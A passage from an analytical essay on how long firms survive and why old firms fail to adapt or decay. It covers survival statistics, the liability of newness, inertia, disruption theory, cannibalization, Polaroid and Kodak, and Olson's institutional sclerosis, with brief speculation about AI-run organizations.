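The starting value is doubtful. The study relies on Compustat, the same database that Daepp and colleagues used, and according to an endnote, Compustat recorded no exits in the study's first 15 years. Companies did disappear in those years. Warner-Lambert, for example, bought American Chicle, an original member of the S&P 500, in 1962. Daepp and colleagues found almost no recorded deaths before 1975, so the gap probably extends well into the period that Reeves and Pueschel use as their baseline. If exits are missing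 from the early years, the study understates the early risk and overstates the later rise.

Reeves and Pueschel argue that Daepp and colleagues, who found that companies of all ages die at a similar rate, may have hidden changes over time by pooling several decades of data. This is a fair criticism, but a year-by-year analysis can't recover exits that nobody recorded. Reeves and Pueschel's figures for the rise in exit risk are also inconsistent. A rise in the five-year risk from 5% to 32% means the annual risk rose about sevenfold, from about 1% to about 7.4%, but elsewhere they say it rose fourfold from 1965.

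Some increase after the 1970s is still plausible. Reeves and Pueschel report that many small, young companies joined the market in the 1980s and 1990s, with a risk of exit more than 25% above average. Part of the rise may reflect this riskier mix of companies, although they also found higher risk among large and old companies. The fastest-growing companies were nearly as likely to exit as the fastest-shrinking ones. Reeves and Pueschel treat this as a trade-off between growth and endurance, but they count acquisitions as exits, so it may just mean that buyers like fast-growing companies.

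The investment researcher Michael Mauboussin concludes the opposite, that corporations are surviving longer, according to the podcast summary *Why Do Companies Die?* (2023). Still, Mauboussin and Callahan estimate that roughly half of American public companies over the past century traded for ten years or less. Index turnover can't show whether industry leaders have become more secure since 1980, because a company can lead its own industry for decades while a boom in another industry pushes it down the rankings.

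## How the risk of death changes with a firm's age

Lists of the largest companies show how often their members change, but not whether a company becomes safer as it gets older. The reassuring argument depends partly on the answer. If the risk of exit keeps falling with age, a few old firms could last very long even though most firms die young. Researchers measure this risk with survival analysis, a branch of statistics that *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) traces to John Graunt's life table of 1662.

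### Hazard and survival

Suppose 1,000 firms start in the same year and 100 of them exit within twelve months. The hazard rate is the probability that a firm still operating at a given age exits in the next year, so here it is 10% in the first year. If the rate stays at 10%, exits fall to 90 in the second year and 81 in the third only because fewer firms are left, and 729 firms remain after three years.

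The survival function, S(t), is the share of the starting group still alive at age t. In this example S(3) is 72.9%, the product of three yearly chances of survival: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. If the risk acts continuously instead of once a year, the product becomes

S(t) = exp(−∫λ(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to t,

where λ(u) is the hazard at age u. The integral is the cumulative hazard, which adds up all the risk a firm has faced by age t. A cumulative hazard of 0.69 leaves half the firms alive, and a cumulative hazard of 10 leaves about 45 in a million.

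When the hazard is constant, the cumulative hazard is λt and the half-life is 0.69 ÷ λ, or about seven years at a hazard of 10% a year. A firm that has lasted fifty years is then as likely to exit in the next year as one that opened yesterday. If the hazard falls with age, older firms are less likely to exit than younger ones. If it rises, they are more likely to exit, just as older people are more likely to die.

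Studies of firms usually end while some of the firms are still alive. Statisticians call these firms censored, because their full lifespans are unknown. Leaving them out makes firms look shorter-lived than they are. For example, suppose one firm exits after four years, another exits after six, and a third is still alive after ten, when the study ends. That is two exits in 20 years of combined life, or 10% a year. Leaving out the third firm would raise the rate to two exits in 10 years, or 20% a year.

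Studies can also miss firms that fail early, because some sample from a register that firms join only some time after they start operating. This problem, called left truncation, leaves hardy firms over-represented in the sample. The usual correction is to count each firm as at risk only from the age at which it came under observation, which requires knowing when the firm began.

### Newness, adolescence and senescence

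In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed "as a general rule" that new organizations fail more often than old ones (quoted in *New Venture Survival*, a review of later research). He called this the liability of newness. Yang and Aldrich (2017) explain in *"The liability of newness" revisited* that the members of a new organization are often strangers who must learn to work together, find money quickly and invent their routines as they go.

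Brüderl and Schüßler (1990), in *Organizational Mortality*, argued instead for a liability of adolescence, using data on businesses registered with the Munich Chamber of Commerce. A new firm starts with some money and goodwill, which can carry it through a "honeymoon" even if business is bad. The risk of failure rises as these run out, peaks and then declines.

Yang and Aldrich thought that how a firm's risk of death changes with age depends on when researchers start counting. They used a survey in which 31,845 American adults were screened in 2005 to find people who were just starting a business, and the founders were then interviewed every year until 2011. They measured the age of the 1,030 ventures in their analysis from when the founders first started work on the idea, often long before any official record existed. The risk of ending was highest at the beginning, at 3.1% a month, and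 fell to 1.5% a month by month 40. Those rates are equivalent to a 31% and a 17% chance of ending within a year. About half of the ventures ended during the study.

The Munich businesses had a peak hazard of 1.8% a month. Yang and Aldrich elsewhere give 2.6% as the highest rate in their data, which doesn't match their 3.1%, but both figures are well above the Munich peak. The honeymoon may therefore be partly an effect of left truncation, because the weakest ventures collapsed before anybody registered them. The comparison is rough, since the two studies cover different countries and decades. Measuring age from such an early stage also means that dropping a plan after three months counts as the death of an organization.

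*The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years* (Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda, 2020) used far more data but began tracking businesses later in their lives. It followed 35 yearly groups of new American establishments, about 21.7 million in all, using Census Bureau records. An establishment is a single workplace, so the closures include branches closed by healthy chains. The table shows the group that was new in March 2011. The yearly counts of open establishments don't quite match the closures, mainly because the Census Bureau later added establishments it had missed.

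| Year of life | Open at the start | Closed during the year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 522,626 | 100,616 | 19.3% |
| Second | 416,101 | 59,673 | 14.3% |
| Third | 368,585 | 44,888 | 12.2% |
| Fourth | 329,142 | 37,860 | 11.5% |
| Fifth | 299,830 | 30,658 | 10.2% |

Across all 35 groups, between 42% and 50% of establishments survived five years. Prieto and colleagues fitted nine mathematical curves to each group to find which best described how the risk of closure changed with age. The data did not support a constant risk in any group, and no group's risk rose throughout the five years. The risk mostly fell, although in 13 groups the best curves showed a brief rise that peaked within six months. That peak is uncertain because the data are yearly, so its timing comes from the shape of the curve rather than from observed closures.

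An earlier study, *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, supported the liability of adolescence. It fitted a log-logistic curve, which allows the risk of death to rise and then fall, and reported that the curve described new establishments fairly well in every industry. But when Prieto and colleagues tested the same curve against more flexible ones, they found no support for it in 31 of their 35 groups.

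These disputes concern the first few years, when hardly any firm has much power. The liability of senescence matters more for private power, because it implies that old organizations become more likely to fail. In this view, they accumulate rules and stale relationships that make change difficult. The best-known evidence is *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die* (Barron, West and Hannan, 1994), which found that the risk of failure rose with age among credit unions (savings and loan cooperatives) in New York City between 1914 and 1990.

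*Establishment Exits in Germany* (2012), a broader study of West German establishments between 1975 and 2006, found that exit rates were substantially higher in the first five years, then fell to a minimum and later rose again. Prieto and colleagues could not have seen such a late rise because they followed each group for only five years.

The German study also found that larger establishments were safer. Old firms tend to be larger than new ones, so their exit rate may be low because of their size, even if age itself makes them weaker. Researchers may therefore find that risk rises with age when they compare firms of the same size but falls when they compare all firms. *Firm age*, a survey in the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics*, tries to clear up this confusion by separating the direct effects of age from the indirect ones. The survey also argues against comparing firms with people,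 because about half of firms exit after three years, there is no upper limit on their age, and their performance does not change with age in any fixed way.

### Half-lives of listed companies

The main evidence that a firm's risk of death does not depend on its age comes from a study of listed companies by Daepp and colleagues. They used the 26,561 companies in their database that reported any sales between 1950 and 2009, and estimated the companies' half-life in four ways.

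| Method | How it works | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Completed lives only | Fits a curve to companies that both appeared and disappeared within the period | 7.0 years |
| Maximum likelihood | Divides the number of exits by all the years that companies lived, including censored ones, and assumes a constant hazard | 11.9 years |
| Kaplan–Meier | Multiplies together each year's chance of survival among the companies still in view | 10.5 years |
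| Nelson–Aalen | Adds up the yearly hazards and converts the total into a survival rate | 10.8 years |

As in the three-firm example, the seven-year estimate is too low because it ignores the 6,873 companies that were still alive at the end. For example, half of the companies that entered the database in 1975 took almost 12 years to disappear. Leaving out the companies still alive in 2009 shortens that half-life by more than two years.

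Daepp and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier and Nelson–Aalen methods, which don't assume a constant hazard, and found that a constant hazard fitted the results well. They found the same pattern in different industries, and for companies that merged as well as those that ended in other ways. A company that had been listed for thirty years seemed about as likely to be bought in the next year as one that had been listed for five.

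But the study counts a company's age from when it first reports sales in the database, which is roughly when it joins the stock market, rather than from its founding. A manufacturer founded in 1890 that first appeared in 1975 would count as a newborn in 1975. The number of companies entering the database also jumped in 1960 and 1974, possibly because its coverage changed. The result can't contradict the liability of newness, since most companies have survived their riskiest years before they list. It is also weak evidence against senescence, because each "age" in the data mixes young companies with very old ones. Daepp and colleagues did find that newly listed companies exit less often in their first few years than a constant hazard implies. They suggest that the money raised by selling shares protects these companies for a while, much like the honeymoon in Munich.

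The constant hazard also fits less well for the longest-lived companies. The curve that Daepp and colleagues fitted to the Kaplan–Meier results gives the share of companies that have died by year t as

M(t) = 0.925 × (1 − e^(−0.074t)).

The 0.925 makes the curve level off with 7.5% of companies still alive, to allow for those that outlasted the study. This means the hazard falls with age, from about 6.8% a year at the start to 4.2% after 30 years and 1.7% after 50. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that the need for this allowance suggests more very long-lived companies than a constant hazard would produce. This excess may be exaggerated, because the companies with the longest records date from the years when the database recorded almost no exits.

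The ages of existing firms deviate from the constant-hazard pattern in a similar way. If the hazard were constant and the same number of firms started each year, the number of firms would fall by the same proportion with each additional year of age, giving an exponential distribution. *Investigating the exponential age distribution of firms* (Coad, 2010) shows that this is roughly true overall, but that the oldest firms are older than the distribution predicts. Very young establishments are also more numerous than expected and face high risks of exit. Individual industries, such as international airlines, follow the pattern less closely.

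### The chance of lasting a century

A constant hazard makes extreme old age very unlikely, which seems to conflict with the existence of companies several centuries old, especially in Japan and Europe. Daepp and colleagues illustrate this with a hazard of 10% a year, which makes the chance of surviving 100 years e^(−10), or about 4.5 in 100,000. If the world has 100 million companies, about 4,500 should reach 100 years and none should reach 200.

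The 10% figure is close to the 9.9% they obtained from completed lives only, a method they considered biased towards early death. Their maximum-likelihood estimate was much lower, at 5.8%.

| Hazard per year | Chance of 100 years | Out of 100 million companies | Chance of 200 years | Out of 100 million companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0045% | 4,500 | 0.0000002% | 0.2 |
| 5.8% | 0.30% | 303,000 | 0.0009% | 917 |

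Reducing the hazard by less than half multiplies the expected number of 100-year-old companies by 67, and the number of 200-year-old companies by more than 4,000, because the difference compounds every year. The existence of some 200-year-old companies is therefore consistent with a constant hazard, but not with every company facing a constant hazard of 10%.

Neither row is a realistic forecast. The rates come from listed companies, but most of the world's companies are small and unlisted. The calculation also treats the 100 million as if they all started at the same time, 100 or 200 years ago. It would still work for companies of mixed ages if equal numbers had started every year, but presumably far fewer started in the 1820s than today. The table does show how low the risk must be for a firm to be likely to last a long time. To have an even chance of lasting a century, a firm needs an average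 hazard of about 0.7% a year, less than an eighth of the lower estimate.

### How a mixture of firms hides the effect of age

Even a hazard that clearly falls with age doesn't prove that any firm gets safer. Suppose a group starts with 500 fragile firms, which always face a 15% annual risk of exit, and 500 robust ones, which always face 2%. The average hazard starts at 8.5% and falls toward 2% because the fragile firms die out faster, leaving a growing share of robust ones.

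| Year | Fragile firms left | Robust firms left | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 222 | 452 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 98 | 409 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 19 | 334 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 0 | 182 | 2.0% |

A researcher who couldn't tell the two kinds of firm apart would conclude that a firm's risk of death falls by a factor of about four over fifty years. This effect could explain much of the liability of newness, if some firms are badly conceived from the start and fail early.

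The half-life of this group is just over ten years, close to most estimates for listed companies. But about 6.6% of its firms would reach 100 years, compared with 0.1% if every firm faced the same constant hazard and the half-life were ten years. A half-life is therefore a poor guide to the longest-lived firms, which matter most to anyone worried about permanent private power.

Real firms probably differ at least as much as those in the example. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (Malevergne, Saichev and Sornette, 2010) cites earlier research that put the average exit rate of Italian firms at 5.7% a year, with about 20% in some industries. Researchers can partly correct for such differences with a proportional hazards model, which multiplies a baseline hazard that depends on age by factors for measured characteristics, such as revenue or ready cash. But the baseline contains everything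 those characteristics don't explain, as *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) notes. If the data don't record management quality, for example, the early exit of badly managed firms will look like an effect of age.

The mixture can also hide ageing. Suppose the risk for each robust firm in the example rose gradually from 2% to 8.5% by year 50. Almost all the survivors would be robust by then, so the average hazard would be about 8.5%, the same as at the start, even though each robust firm had become more than four times as likely to exit. A roughly constant hazard among listed companies is therefore compatible with a real liability of senescence, offset by the early exit of weak companies.

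A firm can also become safer through luck. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026), a recent preprint, models establishments that only just break even. Each establishment's cash reserve rises and falls at random, and the establishment closes when the reserve reaches zero. Those still open after many years are mostly the ones that built up a large reserve early on, so their hazard is lower, although their managers are no better than anyone else's. Unlike the robust firms in the mixture, they really have become safer with age, but every establishment in the model closes eventually.

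The model assumes that a firm with several establishments lasts until the last one closes. It predicts that the share of firms surviving to age t falls roughly in proportion to t^(−0.32) over the first 30 years. The exponent in American Census data is −0.295, which matches the prediction within the margin of error. On that curve, a firm's annual risk of death at age t is 0.295 ÷ t, so it falls from about 3% at age ten to 1% at age thirty.

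The model fits single establishments less well. Its formula implies that 45% of establishments open at age one should still be open at age five, but in the 2011 group that Prieto and colleagues studied, the share was 61%. This mismatch isn't decisive, because the formula is an approximation that should work better at longer ages. For firms, extending the curve to a century would leave about a quarter of one-year-old firms alive, compared with 0.3% of all firms if a constant 5.8% died each year. That is hard to believe, so the hazard presumably stops falling so steadily at some age beyond the 30 years in the data.

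## Why successful firms fail to adapt

Firms keep exiting long after their risky early years. By then they have customers, cash and experience that newer rivals lack, so they seem well placed to copy better methods, yet many don't. Researchers disagree about whether these firms can't change, misjudge what is coming, or foresee it but have good financial reasons to wait. In the last case, better judgement would not prevent their exit.

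### Why reliable organizations change slowly

Structural inertia is the tendency of organizations to change more slowly than their environment. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman developed the idea in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). By this definition, a firm that reorganizes every year is still inert if its market changes every month.

They argue that customers, investors and regulators favour organizations that deliver the same quality every time and can explain how they reached their decisions. An organization can do this only if its roles and routines stay much the same, which makes them hard to change. Because unreliable organizations tend to fail, most survivors resist change. An airline that rewrote its maintenance procedures every month might eventually find better ones, but most passengers would avoid it in the meantime.

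Hannan and Freeman also thought that changing an organization's core, such as its mission or main technology, is dangerous in itself. Staff must learn new roles and follow untested routines, so the organization faces something like the liability of newness again. *Organizational Ecology*, a short summary of this school of thought, contrasts it with theories in which organizations do well by adapting.

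Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derive a theorem that the median level of inertia rises over time in a population that no new organizations join. Flexible organizations exit sooner, so inert ones make up a growing share of the survivors, even though no single organization has become more inert. They also derive that this selection is stronger when the parts of an organization depend on one another in intricate ways that its members can't easily see.

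The argument assumes that restructuring is riskier than staying the same. If the market changes enough to reverse that, most organizations in the population are bad at changing.

### The competence trap

A firm can also become stuck by getting better at what it does. The organizational theorist James March explained why in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploration means trying new possibilities, and exploitation means refining familiar ones. Exploitation usually produces good results sooner and more reliably, so an organization that learns from results tends to do more of it.

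A firm's performance depends on both the potential of a method and the firm's skill at it. Suppose an old method could earn 10, and the firm earns 9 from it because it is 90% proficient. A new method could earn 15, but the firm is only 40% proficient at it and would earn 6. In this situation, called a competence trap, staying with the old method looks sensible, and another year of practice makes it look even better, although the new method would earn 13.5 at 90% proficiency.

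March also built a computer model of how an organization and its members learn from each other. Reality in the model consists of 30 facts, each either true or false. Each of 50 members starts with a random belief, or no opinion, about each fact. The organization also has a "code", meaning its official rules, procedures and beliefs, which starts with no opinions. Two things then happen in every period:

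- Members learn from the code. When the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with a fixed probability, which represents how quickly the organization socializes people.
- The code learns from the best-informed members. It tends to move towards the majority view among those who are right about more facts than it is.

Nobody observes reality directly, so an organization's code, meaning its shared beliefs, can improve only by taking in beliefs from members who disagree with it. Eventually all the members hold the same beliefs as the code, including the mistaken ones, and learning stops.

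In 80 runs of March's model for each combination of learning speeds, the organization ended up knowing most when the code learned quickly and the members learned slowly. Quick learners benefited at first, because the code was usually more accurate than the average member. But they abandoned correct beliefs that the code had not yet adopted. For any average speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than members who all learned at the same speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners gained most from it, so no individual had a reason to learn slowly.

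Staff turnover can provide the missing disagreement. When March replaced members at random, the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. But if members learned quickly from the code, moderate turnover still improved it, because some recruits were right where the code was wrong.

Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing each period. Without turnover, the accuracy of the organization's code rose, then fell until it was no better than guessing. At that rate of change, a code that has stopped changing loses half its advantage over guessing in about 17 periods. When 10% of members left each period, the code stayed moderately accurate indefinitely. March warned that the benefit would shrink if the organization recruited people who already agreed with its code.

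Real firms learn directly from sales and failed products as well as from their staff, so the model probably exaggerates how completely an organization can lose touch. But it shows that an organization can stop learning even when its members aren't lazy or self-interested.

March also argued that reliability, which protects a firm from failure, can keep it from leading its field. Suppose a firm performs half a standard deviation better on average than each of 100 rivals, but its results vary only half as much. It would beat any one rival about 67% of the time, but its chance of beating all of them would be only about 1 in 1,800, compared with about 1 in 100 for an ordinary competitor, because beating that many rivals usually takes an exceptional result. March expected computers to often have this effect by making decisions more reliable without improving the average much.

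Evidence from patents is consistent with a competence trap. In *Aging, Obsolescence, and Organizational Innovation* (2000), Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart studied semiconductor and biotechnology firms. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so the citations show how old those inventions are and whether they came from the same firm. Older firms patented more, but they relied more on older technology and on their own previous work. *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, which also uses patent citations, found that firms moved into new technical areas more slowly as they aged. Patents miss much of what firms do, and older firms may file more of them because they have more lawyers. Still, the pattern suggests that a firm can become more productive and less up to date at the same time.

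### Christensen and the disk drives

Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) gives the most famous account of why good firms fail. Christensen began with computer disk drives because their makers came and went quickly, just as geneticists, a friend told him, study fruit flies for their short lives. The diameter of the standard disk shrank from 14 inches, for mainframe computers, to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches, and each change brought in new manufacturers.

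Christensen distinguished between sustaining innovations, which improve a product in ways its main customers already value, and disruptive ones, which are worse by that standard but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. Early 3.5-inch drives held less data than 5.25-inch drives, but their size suited portable computers. Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, sold mainly to desktop computer makers, who wanted more storage. In Christensen's account, it showed them a 3.5-inch drive, found little interest and shelved the project. Newer firms sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portables and kept improving them until they were good enough for desktops, and by then Seagate was behind.

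Christensen believed that the established firm's managers in such cases acted sensibly, listening to their best customers and investing where profits were highest. History News Network's *What the gospel of innovation gets wrong* summarizes his view as being that companies often fail because of the same kind of good decisions that made them successful.

The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in her *New Yorker* article *The Disruption Machine* (2014). According to Slate (2014), she objected that Seagate, the standard example of a disrupted firm, had survived as a leading maker of disk drives. The economist Paul Krugman highlighted her findings that many of the supposed upstarts were long-established firms and that the largest gains often went to firms that made gradual improvements (*An Innovation Lesson From Germany*, 2014).

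She also called the theory circular. In a passage reprinted in Longreads' *Which Kind of Failure Are You?* (2014), she complained that its supporters explain any established firm's failure by saying it didn't disrupt, and any success by saying it hasn't failed yet. Sood and Tellis, who study technological change, also criticize the theory for lacking precise definitions and a predictive model.

According to Kay, Christensen accused Lepore of a "criminal act of dishonesty". Kay thought the stakes were high because disruption is central to corporate strategy. Christensen's co-author Michael Raynor replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that the theory had developed through constant questioning. Will Oremus of Slate, quoted in EdSurge's *Disputing the Theory Behind Disruptive Innovation* (2014), thought Lepore's counterexamples were as selective as Christensen's examples.

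In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh ran a broader test, checking four elements of the theory against all 77 cases in Christensen's first two books on the subject. They interviewed at least one expert on each case and didn't mention disruption until the end, to avoid influencing the answers.

| Element of the theory | Cases that did not fit |
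|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only 7 cases, or 9%, fitted all four elements. Much of this low score comes from the second element, which only 17 cases met. The experts' judgements are also open to dispute. But Christensen and Raynor chose the cases themselves, so one would expect an unusually good fit, yet more than a third of the established firms did not flounder.

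King and Baatartogtokh also found simpler reasons for failure that Christensen's theory leaves out. Bethlehem Steel had agreed to generous pensions and health care while trade barriers protected it, and had to support a growing number of retirees with a shrinking workforce. In at least 40% of cases, new conditions favoured operating on a larger scale. Railways, for example, let a few large meatpackers undercut local butchers who had no history of innovation.

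In at least 30% of cases, established firms lost to newcomers because they were outnumbered. Suppose 3 established firms and 97 newcomers each try a different business model, and each firm has the same chance of finding the best one. A newcomer will win 97% of the time. Outsiders will then mistake what was mostly bad luck for a failure to adapt.

The theory has also made poor forecasts. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned disk-drive firms that if they kept to 2.5-inch drives, makers of 1.8-inch drives would displace them. When an executive at Conner Peripherals disagreed, they replied that he was making exactly the mistake they had described. Manufacturers later abandoned the 1.8-inch format, and the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch formats came to dominate. King and Baatartogtokh still consider the theory a useful warning about short-sighted managers, but not a prediction of what most firms will do.

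The disk drive industry's rapid turnover didn't last either. About a dozen global makers merged into three over the two decades to 2015, according to Igami and Uetake (2016).

### Replacing your own product

Economists explain late innovation without assuming that firms make mistakes. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that an established firm gains less than a newcomer from a new product that takes sales from the firm's old one. This is called the replacement effect, or cannibalization. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an established firm may instead innovate first to keep a rival out.

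Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from an old product and would earn $130 million in total if it also sold a new one. If a newcomer launches the new product instead, the old firm earns $40 million and the newcomer $60 million.

- If no newcomer is likely to appear, the old firm gains only $30 million by launching the product. A newcomer would gain $60 million, so it has more reason to invest.
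- If a newcomer will certainly launch unless the old firm does so first, the old firm must compare $130 million with $40 million. It gains $90 million by acting, and can outbid the newcomer.

The second result requires that one firm selling both products earn more than two competing firms would earn together, which is usually true because competition lowers prices. It also requires that moving first keep the newcomer out, as a patent might. If dozens of newcomers could enter anyway, the old firm would give up some of its existing profits without protecting the rest. Killer acquisitions in the drug industry combine both incentives.

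In the working paper *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2013), Mitsuru Igami measured these incentives in the disk-drive industry, using records of 178 manufacturers over 23 years. Across all the changes in drive size, only about half of the established firms ever made the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998 in detail because both served desktop computers and competed directly. He estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, then used prices to infer production costs and each firm's profits. Finally, he estimated the one-off costs of entering or innovating that best explain when firms adopted the new drive, stayed with the old one or left. The firms in his model look ahead and anticipate their rivals' actions.

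The model let him remove one incentive at a time and see how the gap between newcomers and established firms changed. He measured the gap as the average difference between the share of newcomers and the share of established firms that had adopted the new drive.

| Version of the model | Gap in adoption (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All incentives present | 10.32 |
| Established firms ignore the effect on their old sales | 5.27 |
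| Firms ignore the chance to pre-empt rivals | 16.45 |
| Established firms and newcomers face the same one-off cost | 51.73 |

To remove cannibalization in his model, Igami split each established firm into a division that kept making old drives and a venture that was free to make new ones. This roughly halved the innovation gap between established firms and entrants. Without pre-emption, the gap would have been 59% wider. In the published version, Igami (2017) attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalization.

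Newcomers also faced one-off costs of 4.60 in the model's units, against 1.99 for established firms. Igami concludes that part of what researchers had called organizational inertia could be cannibalization. However, the 4.60 covers entering the industry as well as developing the drive. A newcomer could recover 4.00 by leaving, so its cost of innovation alone may have been 0.60, less than a third of the established firms' cost. Established firms could therefore have been worse at innovating despite their lower total cost. Igami acknowledges this possibility. He also could not calculate standard errors for these costs.

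Even a firm that calculates correctly can also fail to adapt because of when a newcomer enters the market. *Disruptive Timing* presents a theoretical model in which a newcomer can time its entry so that the established firm delays its switch to the new technology or never switches.

### Polaroid's film business

Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, is the best-known case in which managers' beliefs seem to have mattered. Its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to *Technology & Strategy* (Davies, 2009), a set of MIT lecture slides. Its managers believed that long research projects would produce great products, which would create their own market. The SX-70 camera, launched in 1972, took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop. Polaroid made its money from film, as a razor company does from blades, and one manager said of the photographic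 business that "none of it is in the hardware".

Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti's *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (2000) examines how Polaroid responded to digital photography. Polaroid invested in digital imaging early, and its engineers had a prototype digital camera several years before the firm began selling one in 1996. The firm had the technical ability, but its senior managers still believed in selling cameras cheaply and earning profits from film, which digital cameras don't need. They gave digital projects little support unless the projects could fit that model. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

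Polaroid's managers believed that the company's profits had to come from film, and three decades of success supported that belief, which makes the case hard to interpret. March would call it a competence trap, because a method that had worked so well made others look unattractive. Arrow's explanation also fits, because customers who bought digital cameras would buy less film. Tripsas and Gavetti can show what the managers believed, but a single case can't show that different beliefs would have saved the company.

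Inertia may not explain why Kodak, which depended on film, went bankrupt in 2012. Popular accounts blame a refusal to go digital, but Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined half a century of internal documents and reports and found limited evidence of inertia. Kodak spent heavily on research, created separate units for digital technology from the 1980s, bought other imaging firms and sold several digital products.

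Its rival Fujifilm survived, but King and Baatartogtokh report that its digital cameras barely covered their operating costs. Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals to expand into businesses such as coatings and cosmetics. Polaroid's managers may therefore have been right that they couldn't make much money from digital cameras, and wrong to think film could support them for long enough. A firm in that position needs a different business rather than better cameras.

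### Which causes depend on people?

*When Dinosaurs Fly* (2018) reports that research on established firms traces their inertia to existing skills, difficulty in mastering new ones, managers' beliefs and financial incentives. It also notes evidence that such firms often cope well. The question for AI-run organizations is which of these causes would remain without human managers and staff.

| Cause of slow adaptation | Would it affect an organization without human staff? |
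|---|---|
| A new product takes sales from the old one | Yes, if the organization seeks profit and has an old product to lose |
| Newcomers outnumber established firms | Yes, though an organization that can run many experiments cheaply would suffer less |
| Debts, long contracts and specialized equipment | Yes, but it would not build up pension costs like Bethlehem Steel's |
| Customers and regulators demand reliability | Yes, because the demand comes from outside the organization |
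| Practice makes the old method look best | Yes, if it judges methods by their results so far |
| Members come to share the same beliefs | Possibly more than now, if all its AI systems are copies of one model |
| Managers trust the business model that made them successful | Less, unless its AI systems learn the same assumptions from the firm's records |
| Managers protect their careers and departments | Probably much less, since these are human interests |

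AI seems most likely to weaken the last two causes, which are hard to measure. Office politics and the growth of rules may add to them as a firm ages. Cannibalization, by contrast, doesn't depend on human weakness, and it accounts for more than half of the delay in the hard disk drive industry, the one industry where Igami estimated it. An AI manager that maximized profit in 1985 might well have delayed the 3.5-inch drive too.

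Cannibalization slows an established firm's adaptation, but it threatens the firm's survival only when somebody else can introduce the new product. In the example above, a firm with no potential rivals would forgo $30 million a year by not developing the new product, but would still earn its $100 million. An AI-run organization that could keep newcomers out, or buy them early, might therefore survive even if it adapted as slowly as any human firm.

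## How old organizations decay from within

An organization can also get worse at its work while its market stays the same. A ferry company might serve one route for thirty years with the same boats, timetable and passengers. If a repair that once took a phone call now takes four signatures, and the company needs more office staff to run the same service, it has decayed. This differs from failing to adapt, where a firm may do its old work as well as ever but its customers want something else. Even a monopoly with no need to adapt can decay.

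In company data, decay is hard to tell apart from failure to adapt, because researchers usually compare a firm's results with its industry's. By that measure, a firm that stands still while its rivals improve looks the same as one that has become worse.

### Lobbying the boss

Managers decide who gets promoted, which department grows and whose project ends, so employees have a reason to spend working time trying to persuade them. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) called the resulting losses influence costs. These include the effort people put into swaying decisions for their own benefit, the bad decisions that result, and whatever the organization gives up to control the lobbying. Influence costs help explain why one giant firm doesn't run everything. Bringing a supplier under central control saves haggling, but it also gives managers new decisions for employees to lobby over.

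Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that employees try to change decisions that hurt them because they can't easily switch jobs and their contracts usually don't compensate them for the loss. He proposes limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organization.

Suppose two departments want the only floor with good daylight. Getting it is worth $50,000 to the staff of either department, but the company would gain only $2,000 by choosing the right department over the wrong one. If the manager is open to persuasion, each department might spend up to $25,000 of working time for an even chance of winning. Deciding by coin toss would cost the company $1,000 on average, because it would pick the wrong department half the time.

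This theory does not imply that influence costs rise with age, and even a new firm with three employees can have them. But firms usually respond to these costs by making rules, which tend to outlast the problems they were meant to solve.

### How rules accumulate

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that as government bureaus age, they develop more elaborate rules and become more conservative, unless they grow quickly or replace many of their staff. The rules may multiply because each new one creates gaps and conflicts that require others.

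Schulz (1998) tested this idea on the records of a large American research university and found the opposite. The more rules the university had, the more slowly it produced new ones. He argues that an organization with many rules can apply them to new problems, so fewer problems lead it to write new ones.

The total number of rules can still grow, though more slowly, unless the organization abolishes rules as fast as it adds them. An organization that treats every new problem as an old one also learns less. According to a summary on the website Business Psychology, Schulz often found people stretching old rules to cover problems they were poorly suited to. He suggested giving each rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody renews it.

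### Olson's theory, from nations to firms

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) why organized interests might accumulate in a society and slow its growth, a condition called institutional sclerosis.

1. People with a shared interest gain from acting together, but organizing is costly, and each of them would rather leave the work to others. Small groups overcome this more easily than large ones.
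2. Opportunities to organize come up only now and then, so the longer a society is stable, the more groups it will have.
3. Groups often survive after their original purpose has gone.
4. Most groups do better by taking a larger share of existing wealth than by helping to create more.
5. Stable societies therefore collect groups that resist change and reduce total output.

The fourth step depends on who bears the costs. Suppose a group receives 1% of national income. If it spends $10 million campaigning for a reform that adds $500 million to national income, it gets back only $5 million. If it spends the same amount to win a tariff that brings it $50 million but costs the country $500 million, it loses $5 million as its share of the cost and comes out $35 million ahead after campaign spending.

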